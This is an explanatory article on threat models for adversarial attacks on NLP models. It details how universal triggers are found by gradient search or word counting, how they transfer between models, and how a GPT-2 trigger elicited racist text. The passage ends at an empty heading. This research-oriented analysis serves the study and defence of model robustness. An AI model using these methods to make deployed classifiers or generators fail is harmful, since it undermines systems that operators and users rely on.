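# Threat models for adversarial attacks on language models: what access to training data and APIs an attacker needs

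## How an attacker's access is described

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input, or a change to the training data, designed to make the model give a wrong or forbidden output. Researchers had shown by 2004 that such attacks worked on linear classifiers in spam filters, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Security researchers use a threat model to describe what an attacker wants, knows, has and can do, and how practical an attack is depends on how realistic those assumptions are.

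Two people who want the same model to fail can have very different access to it. One is a researcher who has the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its training data on her own computer. She can run the model as often as she likes and calculate how each change to an input would change the output. The other is a stranger with a key to an API, the interface through which a company lets outside programs send text to its model and get answers back. He sees only the answers, he pays for each one, and the company can cut him off. He may be unable to find an attack that she could find in an afternoon, though he may be able to copy it from her paper.

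### Sentence pairs and trigger words

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is a simple setting in which to compare the two. Each example has a premise, a hypothesis and a label for the relation between them. In an invented example, the premise is "A woman is slicing bread in a kitchen." The hypothesis "A woman is preparing food" follows from it, so the label is entailment. "The woman is asleep" cannot be true at the same time, so the label is contradiction. "The woman is making lunch for her children" may or may not be true, so the label is neutral. A model for the task reads both sentences and picks one of the three labels, so its failures are easy to count.

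Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for attacks that would work on any input of such a task. A universal trigger is a short sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that pushes a model towards a chosen output whatever text it precedes or follows. On SNLI one word in front of the hypothesis was enough to bring accuracy on entailment pairs down from 89.94% to 0.55%. The search looks for the trigger that minimises

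average over inputs *t* from *T* of *L*(*ỹ*, *f*(trigger + *t*))

where *f* is the model, *T* is the task's data, *ỹ* is the label the attacker wants, and *L* is the loss, a number that shrinks as the model leans towards that label. The expression contains two things the attacker has to have, the model *f* and the data *T*. Without either, the attacker needs a substitute.

Access to the weights matters because it lets the attacker compute gradients. A gradient shows how fast, and in which direction, the loss would change if each number that represents the input increased slightly. Wallace and colleagues could use it to estimate the effect of every possible replacement word at once, with less computation than one more run of the model.

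An attacker without the weights can train or download another model for the same task, compute gradients on it, and try the resulting attack on the real target. The substitute is called a proxy model, or a surrogate in many papers, and an attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on. Wallace and colleagues built their SNLI triggers on two models, and the triggers also worked on a third that was not used in the search. Transfer is not guaranteed. Vassilev and colleagues report that it depends mainly on how inherently vulnerable the target is and how complex the proxy is.

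### Kinds of access

An attacker may have the target model's own training examples, other examples of the same task, or no examples at all. Anyone can get the full training set of a public benchmark such as SNLI, but an outsider attacking a company's private classifier may have to write sentence pairs by hand. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, treats the quality and quantity of the attacker's data separately, because a few genuine examples support different attacks than many loosely related ones do.

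An attacker can write to training data without being able to read the rest of it, for example by editing a web page that a developer later collects. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build AI systems in industry what outsiders could access. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to the training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. But one in ten of those who kept their data closed drew more than three quarters of it from public sources.

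Attackers differ in how much of the model they can see. Some have the weights, some see scores (a probability or confidence for each label), some see only the output label or text, and some see nothing. Some APIs return scores for only the few most likely labels. Suya and colleagues adapted existing techniques to this partial-score setting and got the best results so far, but their attack still did worse than published attacks that use only the label. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so the extra information does not explain the worse result. A more plausible explanation is that researchers have worked harder on the label-only setting, which would make the strength of published attacks a poor measure of how much a given level of access helps.

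Rate limits, prices and the wish to avoid suspicion all restrict the number of queries, or inputs, an attacker sends to the target. This number is separate from how much of the model the attacker can see. For example, Suya and colleagues describe an attacker who has the model on their own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, and so can query it without limit but cannot read its weights.

Access to training data and access to the model are separate requirements. An attack may need every weight of the model but no data, or the complete training set but no contact with the model. White-box usually means that the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients, and black-box that the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, but many authors add further assumptions to these terms without separating them. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy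 and Rahaman (2026) use a black-box threat model in which the attacker has no weights, gradients or training data and can "iterate across multiple queries", though they don't say how many. They ran seven open-weight models on a local server. Anyone can download those models, so a real attacker could have the weights, and the black-box restriction is an assumption of the experiment.

### Building an attack and using it

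Building an attack can require far more access than using it. Wallace and colleagues had access to gradients when they searched for triggers. Once someone has found a trigger, they can apply it without access to the target model and can share it with people who know nothing about machine learning, who don't need that access either.

Someone using a trigger still needs a way to get the words into an input, but this is a weak requirement and often easy to meet. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 32.8% of respondents let outsiders both submit inputs and see the outputs, 25.1% gave outsiders no access to data, model, inputs or outputs, and 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs. An attacker who already has a finished trigger can use it on a system of this last kind, even though an attacker who needs to learn from the model's outputs can't attack it.

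Most attacks on classifiers work on one input at a time, so an attacker who wants to disguise a hundred messages has to run the search a hundred times and needs access each time. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first plants examples in the training data that tie a pattern to an output, then puts the pattern into an input to trigger that output. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs. Only 4.7% of the practitioners in the survey gave outsiders access to both.

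### Samples and queries

Papers report how many samples and queries an attack needs. A sample is one example of task data, such as a labelled SNLI pair, that the attacker uses to build or check the attack. A query is one input sent to the target. The attacker has to collect and label samples, but the target's provider doesn't see this work. Queries take time and money, and they leave a record with the provider.

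Query counts and sample counts can't be converted into each other, and even counts in the same unit can mislead. In the attack with SNLI triggers, the model that Wallace and colleagues held out received no queries during the search, so the query count for the attack on it was zero. But the attack relied on two other models for the same task and the labelled pairs used to train them. Whether those pairs belong in the sample count is a matter of convention. The same is true of the data behind a pretrained model that the attacker downloads, which someone else collected. Suya and colleagues treat access to such models as a side condition in their scheme, separate from the data the attacker holds.

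Papers count queries in different ways. A figure of 500 may mean 500 queries for each input, or 500 in total to find a trigger that then works on every input. The queries may return full scores or only one label, which carries much less information. Suya and colleagues count only interaction before the final adversarial input as query access, so an attack that sends only that input counts as having no interactive access. They also found papers that claimed to beat an older method after giving the new method more access. In one case, they gave the older method proxy models too, and the claimed advantage disappeared.

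Figures describing an attack rarely include human effort. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. For a criminal in a hurry, the winner's attack may well have been the worse choice, even though it used fewer queries.

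### The NIST categories

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, dates from March 2025. It treats predictive systems, such as an SNLI classifier, separately from generative ones. For predictive systems, it lists six capabilities an attacker may have and three levels of knowledge. White-box attackers know everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). Black-box attackers know little or nothing beyond what queries return. Gray-box attackers have a level of knowledge between these two.

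| Kind of access | Levels that change what an attacker can do | Nearest NIST category |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the training data | The same data, other data for the task, none | No separate capability; part of white-, gray- or black-box knowledge |
| Writing to the training data | How many examples, and whether the attacker sets their labels | Training data control; label limit |
| Seeing the model | Weights, scores, labels, nothing | White-, gray- or black-box knowledge; query access |
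| Number of queries | From none to unlimited | Query access, without a number |
| Placing text in an input when the attack is used | Possible or not | Testing data control |

The two remaining capabilities, control of the model's parameters and control of the source code, concern attackers who can tamper with the system itself.

The middle category, gray-box, is the coarsest. By NIST's wording, it includes both an attacker who has the weights but no training data and one who knows only the architecture. Another common gray-box assumption is that the attacker has data from the same distribution as the training set. An attacker with all the weights and no sentence pairs can therefore share a label with one who has a hundred thousand pairs and has never seen the model, though they would have to attack in quite different ways. Query access likewise covers both labels and confidences. Vassilev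 and colleagues separate the two later, when they divide black-box attacks into score-based and decision-based ones. They add that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but they give this figure to describe the methods, not to define the attacker's access.

Researchers still use the three labels. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys attacks on models that take images or sound as well as text. It classifies 65 works: 36 as black-box, 16 as white-box, 4 as gray-box and 9 as having mixed assumptions.

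### Whether real attackers compute gradients

At a research seminar in 2022, several participants from industry made the same objection to academic work on these attacks: "Real attackers guess." To check this, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company with a deep-learning detector for phishing websites, and examined pages from July 2022 that the detector had been uncertain about (about 9,000 according to their slides, 4,600 according to NIST's later account). Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training set. In a small group that they analysed by hand, the attackers had used the old tricks of cropping, masking or blurring an image.

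They explain this by noting that attackers use the easiest method that works, and that a deployed system is seldom a bare model that answers every query. One of their cases is Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision combines the layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell what effect each change had. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors, which operators do not build for outsiders to query.

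The survey by Grosse and colleagues supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Of 11 papers on black-box attacks at test time, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents gave as their limit. Far more respondents allowed no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 (about 16%) or an unlimited number (also about 16%). Adding up the larger limits, roughly 24% of the systems would have allowed enough queries for an attack that takes 1,000. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do, but that every threat model they examined occurs in practice. Their figures are from 2023 and exclude people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about public chat services.

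The evidence that real attackers don't compute gradients is also incomplete. The analysts reviewed uncertain cases, which contain attacks that only partly worked. The detector would have confidently labelled a well-optimised page "harmless", so the analysts would never have seen it. Incident databases also omit attacks that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues write in their slides, on whether real attackers compute gradients, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

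Vassilev and colleagues accept that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but say the main reason to study them is to see how a system, and any proposed protection, holds up against the worst adversary. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) supports this approach. It examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and got around seven. The kind of defence it describes makes gradient-based attacks fail without removing the weakness those attacks exploit, so it could pass a test that used only weaker attackers.

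An attacker can also reach the same result without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would search in much the same way, trying random changes and keeping the best one. If so, gradients save effort, and a white-box test gives a rough idea of what a patient attacker could find without them. The paper does not measure how similar the two searches are, and whether the attacker without gradients is a threat depends on how many extra queries the search would need.

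The objection is much weaker for universal triggers, because only the person who builds the trigger has to compute gradients. That person can be an academic who publishes the trigger, and an attacker can then use it without computing any gradients.

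## One-word triggers on SNLI, found with labelled data and full model access

When Wallace and colleagues searched for SNLI triggers in 2019, they had the weights of two trained classifiers and thousands of labelled sentence pairs from the classifiers' training corpus. Later papers describe the method as data-intensive, and one puts the requirement at 9,000 labelled examples. The steps of the search show what the examples are for and why 9,000 is a poor guide to how many an attacker needs.

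### How the search finds a word

On SNLI, the search minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the attacker's target label. For example, if the target is contradiction and the inputs are entailment pairs, a pair has a loss of about 3.9 when the model gives contradiction a 2% probability, and about 0.01 when it gives 99%. The best trigger is the word that produces the lowest average loss over all the inputs.

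A program can't improve a word by nudging it, because there is nothing halfway between "the" and "nobody". But a classifier first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the loss changes smoothly with those numbers. Wallace and colleagues built on HotFlip, a 2018 attack that uses this fact. They put "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch of examples, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of that word, and averaged it over the batch. If *e* is the embedding of the current word and *g* is the average gradient, the replacement rule is

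choose the *e′* in *V* with the smallest (*e′* − *e*) · *g*

where *V* holds the embeddings of all the words in the vocabulary. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. The sum is an estimate of how much the loss would change if *e′* replaced *e*, so the most negative value is the best.

Here is one replacement with invented embeddings of two numbers each (real ones have hundreds). The current word sits at (0, 0). The batch contains two sentence pairs, with gradients (0.9, −0.4) and (0.1, −1.6), so the average is (0.5, −1). There are two candidate words, at (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and they score

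(1 × 0.5) + (1 × −1) = −0.5

(−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −1) = −1.5

The attack selects the word at (−1, 1). The gradients for the individual pairs show why a universal trigger should be chosen using the average. By the same estimate, the word at (1, 1) would lower the loss on the second pair by 1.5 but raise it on the first by 0.5, whereas the word at (−1, 1) would lower it on both pairs, by 1.3 and 1.7.

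The gradient estimate assumes the loss changes linearly, which is accurate only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is a large one. The search therefore uses the scores only to make a shortlist. For SNLI, it took the 40 best-scoring words, ran the model on the batch with each one, and kept the word with the lowest actual loss. It then repeated the step from the new word. Without the gradient, an attacker would have no shortlist and would have to try words one by one.

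### What one word did to three classifiers

The search used two SNLI classifiers, ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model, 2017) and DA (Decomposable Attention, 2016). Both use GloVe, a published table with one fixed embedding per word. Wallace and colleagues averaged the two models' gradients and ran the search on SNLI's development set, which is separate from the training data and intended for tuning. They then measured the triggers on the test set, with these two models and the held-out third, DA-ELMo. The table gives each model's accuracy on pairs of one class, without a trigger and with one word in front of the hypothesis.

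| Pairs and trigger | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, no trigger | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment, "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Neutral, no trigger | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral, "nobody" | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Contradiction, no trigger | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradiction, "joyously" | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradiction when "nobody" was added in front. Four other words ("never", "sad", "scared" and "championship") were nearly as strong, and each cut every model's accuracy on entailment to 1.51% or less. The paper's abstract reports a fall from 89.94% to 0.55%. The 89.94% is the average of the three models' starting accuracies. The 0.55% may come from "championship", which has that average over the three models, while the average for "nobody" is 0.23%.

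On neutral pairs, only ESIM's accuracy fell to almost zero, although the paper describes the other models' accuracy that way too. With the five best words for neutral pairs, accuracy averaged about 16% for DA and about 19% for DA-ELMo.

Triggers were far less effective on contradiction pairs. The five best words against them, which differed from those used on the other classes, lowered accuracy by an average of 8.0 points on ESIM, 18.2 on DA and 19.4 on DA-ELMo. Almost all the errors they caused were contradiction pairs labelled neutral. With "joyously" in front, DA called 29.04% of contradiction pairs neutral and only 0.03% entailment, down from 5.10% entailment without a trigger. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't add to that overlap because it is the same regardless of the premise.

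That would explain why triggers can't push pairs into entailment, but not why so few contradiction pairs move to neutral. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024) attributes this to words that give the label away, which are more common in contradiction hypotheses and remain after the attacker adds a trigger. By the paper's count, the five most telling words of each class occur 312 times for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. The two explanations are compatible, but neither paper tests its own, for example by attacking only contradiction pairs without such words.

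Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, reran the attack from the original code and found the same lopsided pattern. Their trigger "mars" cut entailment accuracy from 90.96% to 0.12%, while their best words against contradiction only lowered accuracy on that class from 79.5% to between 60% and 66%. They used the development set instead of the test set, which could slightly overstate the triggers' effect. For entailment, the gradient was hardly necessary, because a word picked from a random sample did almost as well.

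### How far the result transfers

Of the three models in the experiment, DA-ELMo is the closest to one an outsider would attack. Wallace and colleagues say its accuracy fell the most. On entailment pairs, its drop was larger mainly because it started higher, since average accuracy ended below 1% for all three models. On neutral pairs, ESIM's accuracy fell more.

DA-ELMo is also similar to DA, one of the models used in the search. The two have the same architecture and were trained on the same sentence pairs, but DA-ELMo uses embeddings from ELMo, a language model that represents a word differently in different sentences. The result is good evidence that a trigger still works when the embeddings change, but weaker evidence that it would work against a target someone else has trained on other data.

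Triggers found by searching a single model transfer less reliably. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, ran the search of Wallace and colleagues on ESIM alone and tested the resulting words on DA. "Nobody" transferred almost perfectly, leaving DA with 0.18% accuracy on entailment. "Whatsoever" reduced ESIM's accuracy to 0.6%, about as low as "nobody" did, but left DA at 43%. An attacker who sees only ESIM can't tell which of the two words will transfer. Averaging the gradients of two models probably removes some of the words that work on only one of them, so access to a second model is useful even when neither is the target.

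### When the new label may be right

An attack on a classifier is supposed to make it wrong, but *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) objects that the SNLI triggers, such as "nobody", alter the meaning of the input, so the changed prediction can be correct. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) describes using the gradients of the transformer RoBERTa to search for one-word triggers against a model that checks claims. The strongest triggers were often negations such as "not", "neither" and "nowhere".

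The objection is serious for "nobody" and "never". If someone reads "nobody a woman makes a purchase" as a clumsy version of "no woman made a purchase", contradiction is the right answer. The objection may also apply to "sad" and "scared", which moved about 94% of DA's entailment pairs to neutral. A reader can't tell from a premise about a woman at a food stall whether she is sad, so neutral is at least defensible. The objection is hard to extend to "championship", which moved 98.40% of entailment pairs to neutral and adds no readable claim to most sentences.

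Wallace and colleagues guarded against this problem when they attacked a classifier of film reviews. They barred words that express a sentiment, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review proves little. They describe no such filter for negations on SNLI. The fall to near zero therefore measures how strongly one word can move the models, and gives only an upper limit on how many true errors that word causes.

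This difference matters to an attacker because someone who wants a filter to pass a particular message gains nothing from a trigger that reverses the message's meaning.

### How many examples the search needs

Singla and colleagues write that earlier methods need 3,000 samples per class to find SNLI triggers, and they list 9,000 in a table of the samples "required". The column with that number gives the size of the validation set, also called the development set. A notebook by Potts on the corpus puts that set at 10,000 pairs and the training set at 550,152. The entailment class of the development set has 3,329 pairs, which can be worked out from the accuracy that Arockiaraj and colleagues report without a trigger (0.909582, or 3,028 correct answers out of 3,329). So 3,000 per class is roughly what the development set contains. Wallace and colleagues used that amount, and nobody established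 it as a minimum by testing smaller samples.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) later used the same set-up to look for triggers that read more like ordinary English, building them on the development set and evaluating them on the test set.

The total of 9,000 also covers three attacks. An attacker who wants the model to label entailment pairs as contradiction needs only entailment pairs. Wallace and colleagues illustrate their method with a batch made up entirely of positive reviews, which they want the model to classify as negative. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020), a paper on detecting such triggers, writes the loss as a sum over just the inputs whose true label differs from the target. The loss uses the true label only to select these inputs, and an attacker who writes entailment pairs himself already knows their label.

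No one seems to have published an experiment that shrinks the SNLI sample step by step and records when the trigger weakens. Singla and colleagues say the strength of such attacks depends on the amount of data, but they cite work on images.

Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, come closest to testing whether more labelled data gives a stronger trigger. They attacked a classifier that flags unfair clauses in terms of service. Their development set had 8,279 clauses, about 900 unfair and 7,400 fair, and they built triggers against both classes. A trigger of three whole words cut the classifier's score from 80.1% to 58.4% on unfair clauses and from 97.7% to 69.8% on fair ones, which are relative losses of 27% and 28.5%. With eight words, the losses were 83% and 90%. If each search used all the clauses of its class, about eight times as many examples produced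 only a slightly stronger trigger.

This comparison is rough, because one class may be easier to flip than the other, and because the starting figures, which the paper calls accuracies, are the same as its F1 scores for the two classes (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number). Xu and colleagues suggest their small dataset as one explanation for why their triggers were weaker than those on SNLI. The comparison still counts against that explanation.

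Checking a trigger, as opposed to finding one, takes few examples. Suppose an attacker tries a word on 100 randomly chosen entailment pairs and the model gets them all wrong. If the model's true accuracy with that word were 3% or higher, 100 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so the attacker can be 95% confident that the accuracy is below about 3%. If the attacker had tried 40 shortlisted words on the same pairs and kept the best, allowing for luck in that choice would raise the limit to about 6.5%. Even after trying every word in a 40,000-word vocabulary, about 450 pairs with no correct answers would bring the limit back to 3%.

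A few hundred examples are therefore enough to confirm that a trigger reduces accuracy to almost zero, but too few to distinguish 0.15% accuracy from 0.03%. If a trigger left 0.15% accuracy, the model would get every answer wrong in a sample of 100 about 86% of the time. A researcher ranking triggers needs this distinction, but an attacker does not.

Weak triggers take more examples to check, so the 3,000 examples per class are most useful where the attack works worst. On contradiction pairs, the average trigger lowered ESIM's accuracy by 8 points, to about 78%. An estimate from 100 pairs has a standard error of about 4 points, so an 8-point fall could be hard to separate from noise. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error would fall to 1.3 points.

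This arithmetic doesn't show how many examples the gradient search needs to find a good word. A small batch gives a noisier average gradient, so the shortlist may leave out the best candidates. But several words in SNLI's vocabulary bring entailment accuracy close to zero, so the search can miss some of them and still succeed. A few hundred pairs would probably be enough for entailment, and testing this would take little compute.

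### Reading comprehension and text generation

Wallace and colleagues also attacked two tasks with different data needs. The first was SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model answers a question by marking a stretch of words in a paragraph. The trigger goes in front of the paragraph and contains the answer the attacker wants, surrounded by words that make the model choose it. The researchers found these surrounding words using 2,000 examples held out from the training data, and they built a separate trigger for each question type. For "where" questions the target answer was "new york", and the model under attack, BiDAF, gave exactly that answer 46.7% of the time. The rates were similar for "who" and "when" questions, and 31.6% for "why" questions.

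The search for each trigger may again have used fewer than 2,000 examples. Only 155 of the 2,455 questions on which the paper reports results are "why" questions. If the held-out examples had the same mix, at most about 126 of them were "why" questions.

Transfer was much less consistent than on SNLI. The "new york" trigger succeeded 46.7% of the time on BiDAF but only 5.9% of the time on a version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings. A new trigger, found by searching on two copies of BiDAF with different random starts, reached 30.7% on the ELMo version. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of 72% for "why" questions, but this required query access to the ELMo version, which was used to test which words to remove from a finished trigger. An attacker without query access would have had only the original trigger, which succeeded 49.7% of the time.

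The second task was text generation with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that continues whatever text it receives. The aim was to find a trigger that would make the model continue with racist text. At first the search used racist tweets as the target texts and other tweets as the user's input. Thirty hand-written target sentences of about ten words each, with no user inputs, gave similar results. The trigger had six tokens. The researchers judged 63% of 100 samples from the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to be explicitly racist, and 58% of 100 samples from the next larger version.

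Thirty sentences is a hundredth of the number of examples used in the SNLI attack, and anyone could write them in an hour without having seen GPT-2's training data. The criterion for success was also looser, since any output with the right kind of content counted, whereas an SNLI trigger has to produce one particular label. GPT-2 was not trained to refuse to produce such content, so its result is weak evidence of how much data an attack on a current chat model would need. It does show that the search method can work without the thousands of examples used in the SNLI attack.

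### Later tests on transformers

ESIM and DA predate the now-standard transformers, so their near-total failures on SNLI could have been specific to older models. Verma and Agarwal tested this with ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained transformer they trained on SNLI. They used ESIM's gradients to find one-word triggers and treated ELECTRA as a black box.

Accuracy fell from 90.23% to 25.78% on entailment pairs and from 86.70% to 25.76% on neutral pairs. Accuracy on contradiction pairs again stayed high, going from 91.06% to 83.63%. The attack thus transferred to a newer kind of model, but much less completely than to DA-ELMo. ELECTRA's pretraining on a large body of text may have made it more resistant. The test design may also have contributed to the difference, since the search used one model instead of two, and the result covers several trigger words, while the most striking SNLI figures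 come from the single best one.

They also put random words from the SNLI vocabulary in front of the hypotheses. This cut entailment accuracy from 90.23% to 71.20% but made little difference to the other two classes. An attacker could therefore do nearly a third of the damage to entailment accuracy with a randomly chosen word.

When the attacker has the transformer's own weights, the results are close to the original ones, at least with longer triggers. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) attacked a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT. Five tokens cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and ten cut it to 0.4%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 10% with five tokens and 1.6% with ten. The clause detector that Xu and colleagues attacked was also a transformer, pretrained on legal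 text. Their strongest trigger, which had eight tokens, cut its accuracy on unfair clauses to 12.8%. Neither paper tested one-word triggers, so the results don't show whether one word would have been enough. On SNLI, the dataset itself helps the attacker, because most of the triggers are words that occur in it unusually often with the target label.

A developer can train a model against known triggers. Verma and Agarwal trained ELECTRA further on 6,000 examples, half of which began with triggers, and its accuracy under attack returned to about 90%. They tested the retrained model on the same kind of trigger and did not search for new ones. Arockiaraj and colleagues ran 100 rounds of finding new triggers and retraining, using film reviews. Accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 49%, so an attacker who could keep searching could still make the model misclassify about half the reviews.

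### What an outsider would lack

The development set is the easiest of the SNLI attack's requirements to replace, though it looks like the largest. Singla and colleagues are right that attackers rarely have a company's training data, but if a few hundred entailment pairs are enough, a patient outsider could write them. Those pairs would differ in style from the target's training data, and it is unknown how that would affect the trigger.

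The trained models are harder to get. ESIM and DA were trained on the same 550,152 pairs as the target. Wallace and colleagues note that all the models they attacked on a given task shared a dataset, and they leave for future work whether triggers transfer between datasets. The test on ELECTRA has the same limitation. Someone attacking a private classifier would have neither the target's gradients nor another model trained on its data. If the trigger works because of quirks in that data, as on SNLI, searching with a model trained on other data may turn up words that don't fool the target.

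A search over tokens can return fragments of words, or the marker that a model uses internally to separate two passages, and Xu and colleagues found both in their triggers. A researcher can insert these tokens directly, but an outsider can only send text, which the system may not split into the intended tokens. In their experiment, restricting the search to whole words weakened the attack only slightly, with the best eight-token trigger leaving 13.9% accuracy instead of 12.8%.

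The experiments also let the attacker choose exactly where the trigger goes. On SQuAD, moving the trigger for "who" questions from the front of the paragraph to the end cut its success rate from 34.4% to 13.5%, while the same move raised the rate for the "why" trigger from 31.6% to 37.4%. An outsider who can add a comment at the bottom of a web page, but can't edit the top, would have to build the trigger for that position, and would need to know how the system assembles its input to do so.

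## Triggers from the dataset alone, with no model

An attacker who has SNLI's labelled sentence pairs but no model can find strong triggers by counting words. The attacker looks for words that occur mostly in hypotheses with one label, then puts one of them in front of hypotheses that have a different label. A model trained on those pairs has probably learned to connect the word with its usual label, so the attacker can exploit that connection without a gradient-based search.

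### Counting words

The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ]

Suppose a word appears in 100 of 9,000 hypotheses, 90 of them contradictions, and the three labels are equally common. Then *p*(word, label) is 90/9,000, *p*(word) is 100/9,000 and *p*(label) is 1/3. Dividing the first by the product of the other two gives 2.7, so the PMI is log₂(2.7), or about 1.43. A PMI of zero means no association. A word that occurs with only one label has the highest possible PMI here, log₂(3), or about 1.58.

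With only 300 hypotheses, the same word would appear about three times, which is too few for a reliable estimate. A word unrelated to the labels that also appears three times has a 1 in 27 chance of appearing only in contradictions, which would give it the maximum score and rank it above the useful word. A small sample contains many rare words, so this will happen to some of them.

*Competency Problems* (2021) makes the same criticism of PMI. When the labels are equally common, PMI ranks words purely by the share of their occurrences that have the label, however few those occurrences are. The paper uses a z-statistic instead:

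*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

where *p̂* is that share, *p*₀ is the share expected by chance and *n* is the number of occurrences. The word with 90 contradictions out of 100 scores 12.0, and a word with three out of three scores 2.4. *CKBP v2* (2023), which applies this test to a dataset of commonsense facts, ignores words that occur fewer than 20 times. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, kept PMI but added 100 to the raw counts, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero.

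Word frequencies in SNLI suggest how much data counting needs. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) reports that "Nobody" appears 592 times in 133,629 pairs, with 93% of those occurrences in contradictions. At that rate, 9,000 hypotheses would contain it about 40 times and 300 would contain it once or twice. An attacker would need about 4,500 labelled hypotheses to see it 20 times. Counting therefore needs no model but requires more data than the gradient search, for which a few hundred pairs would probably be enough.

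Some attackers could guess a trigger without the data or the model. Arockiaraj and colleagues included a hard-coded trigger, "Except", as a simple baseline, and it cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 5.1%. But if they tried several words and kept the best, the choice relied on the model.

### Counted words as triggers

Wallace and colleagues tested whether words with high PMI work as triggers. When they put three of the top words for contradiction in front of entailment hypotheses, the DA classifier's accuracy fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". Their gradient search found "nobody", which lowered accuracy slightly further, to 0.15%. But "nobody" has the highest PMI for contradiction of any word in SNLI, so an attacker who took the top word from the list would have chosen the same trigger.

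The objection that a trigger changes the sentence's meaning may apply to "no", but putting "tv" in front of a sentence about a woman at a food stall seems unlikely to make that sentence contradict its premise.

Counting would have missed some of the words that the search found. All ten of the search's triggers towards contradiction were in the top 3% of the vocabulary by PMI, and most of those towards neutral also ranked high. Of the ten towards entailment, five were below the 90th percentile, and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd. An attacker loses little by missing these words, because hardly any pairs can be pushed into entailment.

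The direct test covers only three words, one model and one class. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) compared the two approaches on a different attack, word replacement. Replacement rules derived from attacks on models transferred better to new models than rules built from PMI alone, so access to some model still helped with that attack.

Counting words did poorly on SQuAD, the question-answering benchmark. Wallace and colleagues counted which words tend to appear within four words of the answer to each type of question. They surrounded the attacker's chosen answer with words drawn at random from the ten highest-scoring ones, made 20 triggers this way for each question type, and kept the best. The table shows how often the BiDAF model gave the chosen answer.

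| Question type | Chosen answer alone | With high-PMI words | With gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

The counted words added much to the answer alone only on "who" questions. Even these figures overstate what the dataset alone can achieve, because choosing the best of 20 triggers required running the models. The method probably failed partly because PMI scores each word separately, while a SQuAD trigger depends on the order of its words. When the researchers shuffled the words around the answer in the "why" trigger, its average success rate fell from 31.6% to 1.7%.

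### Where the patterns come from

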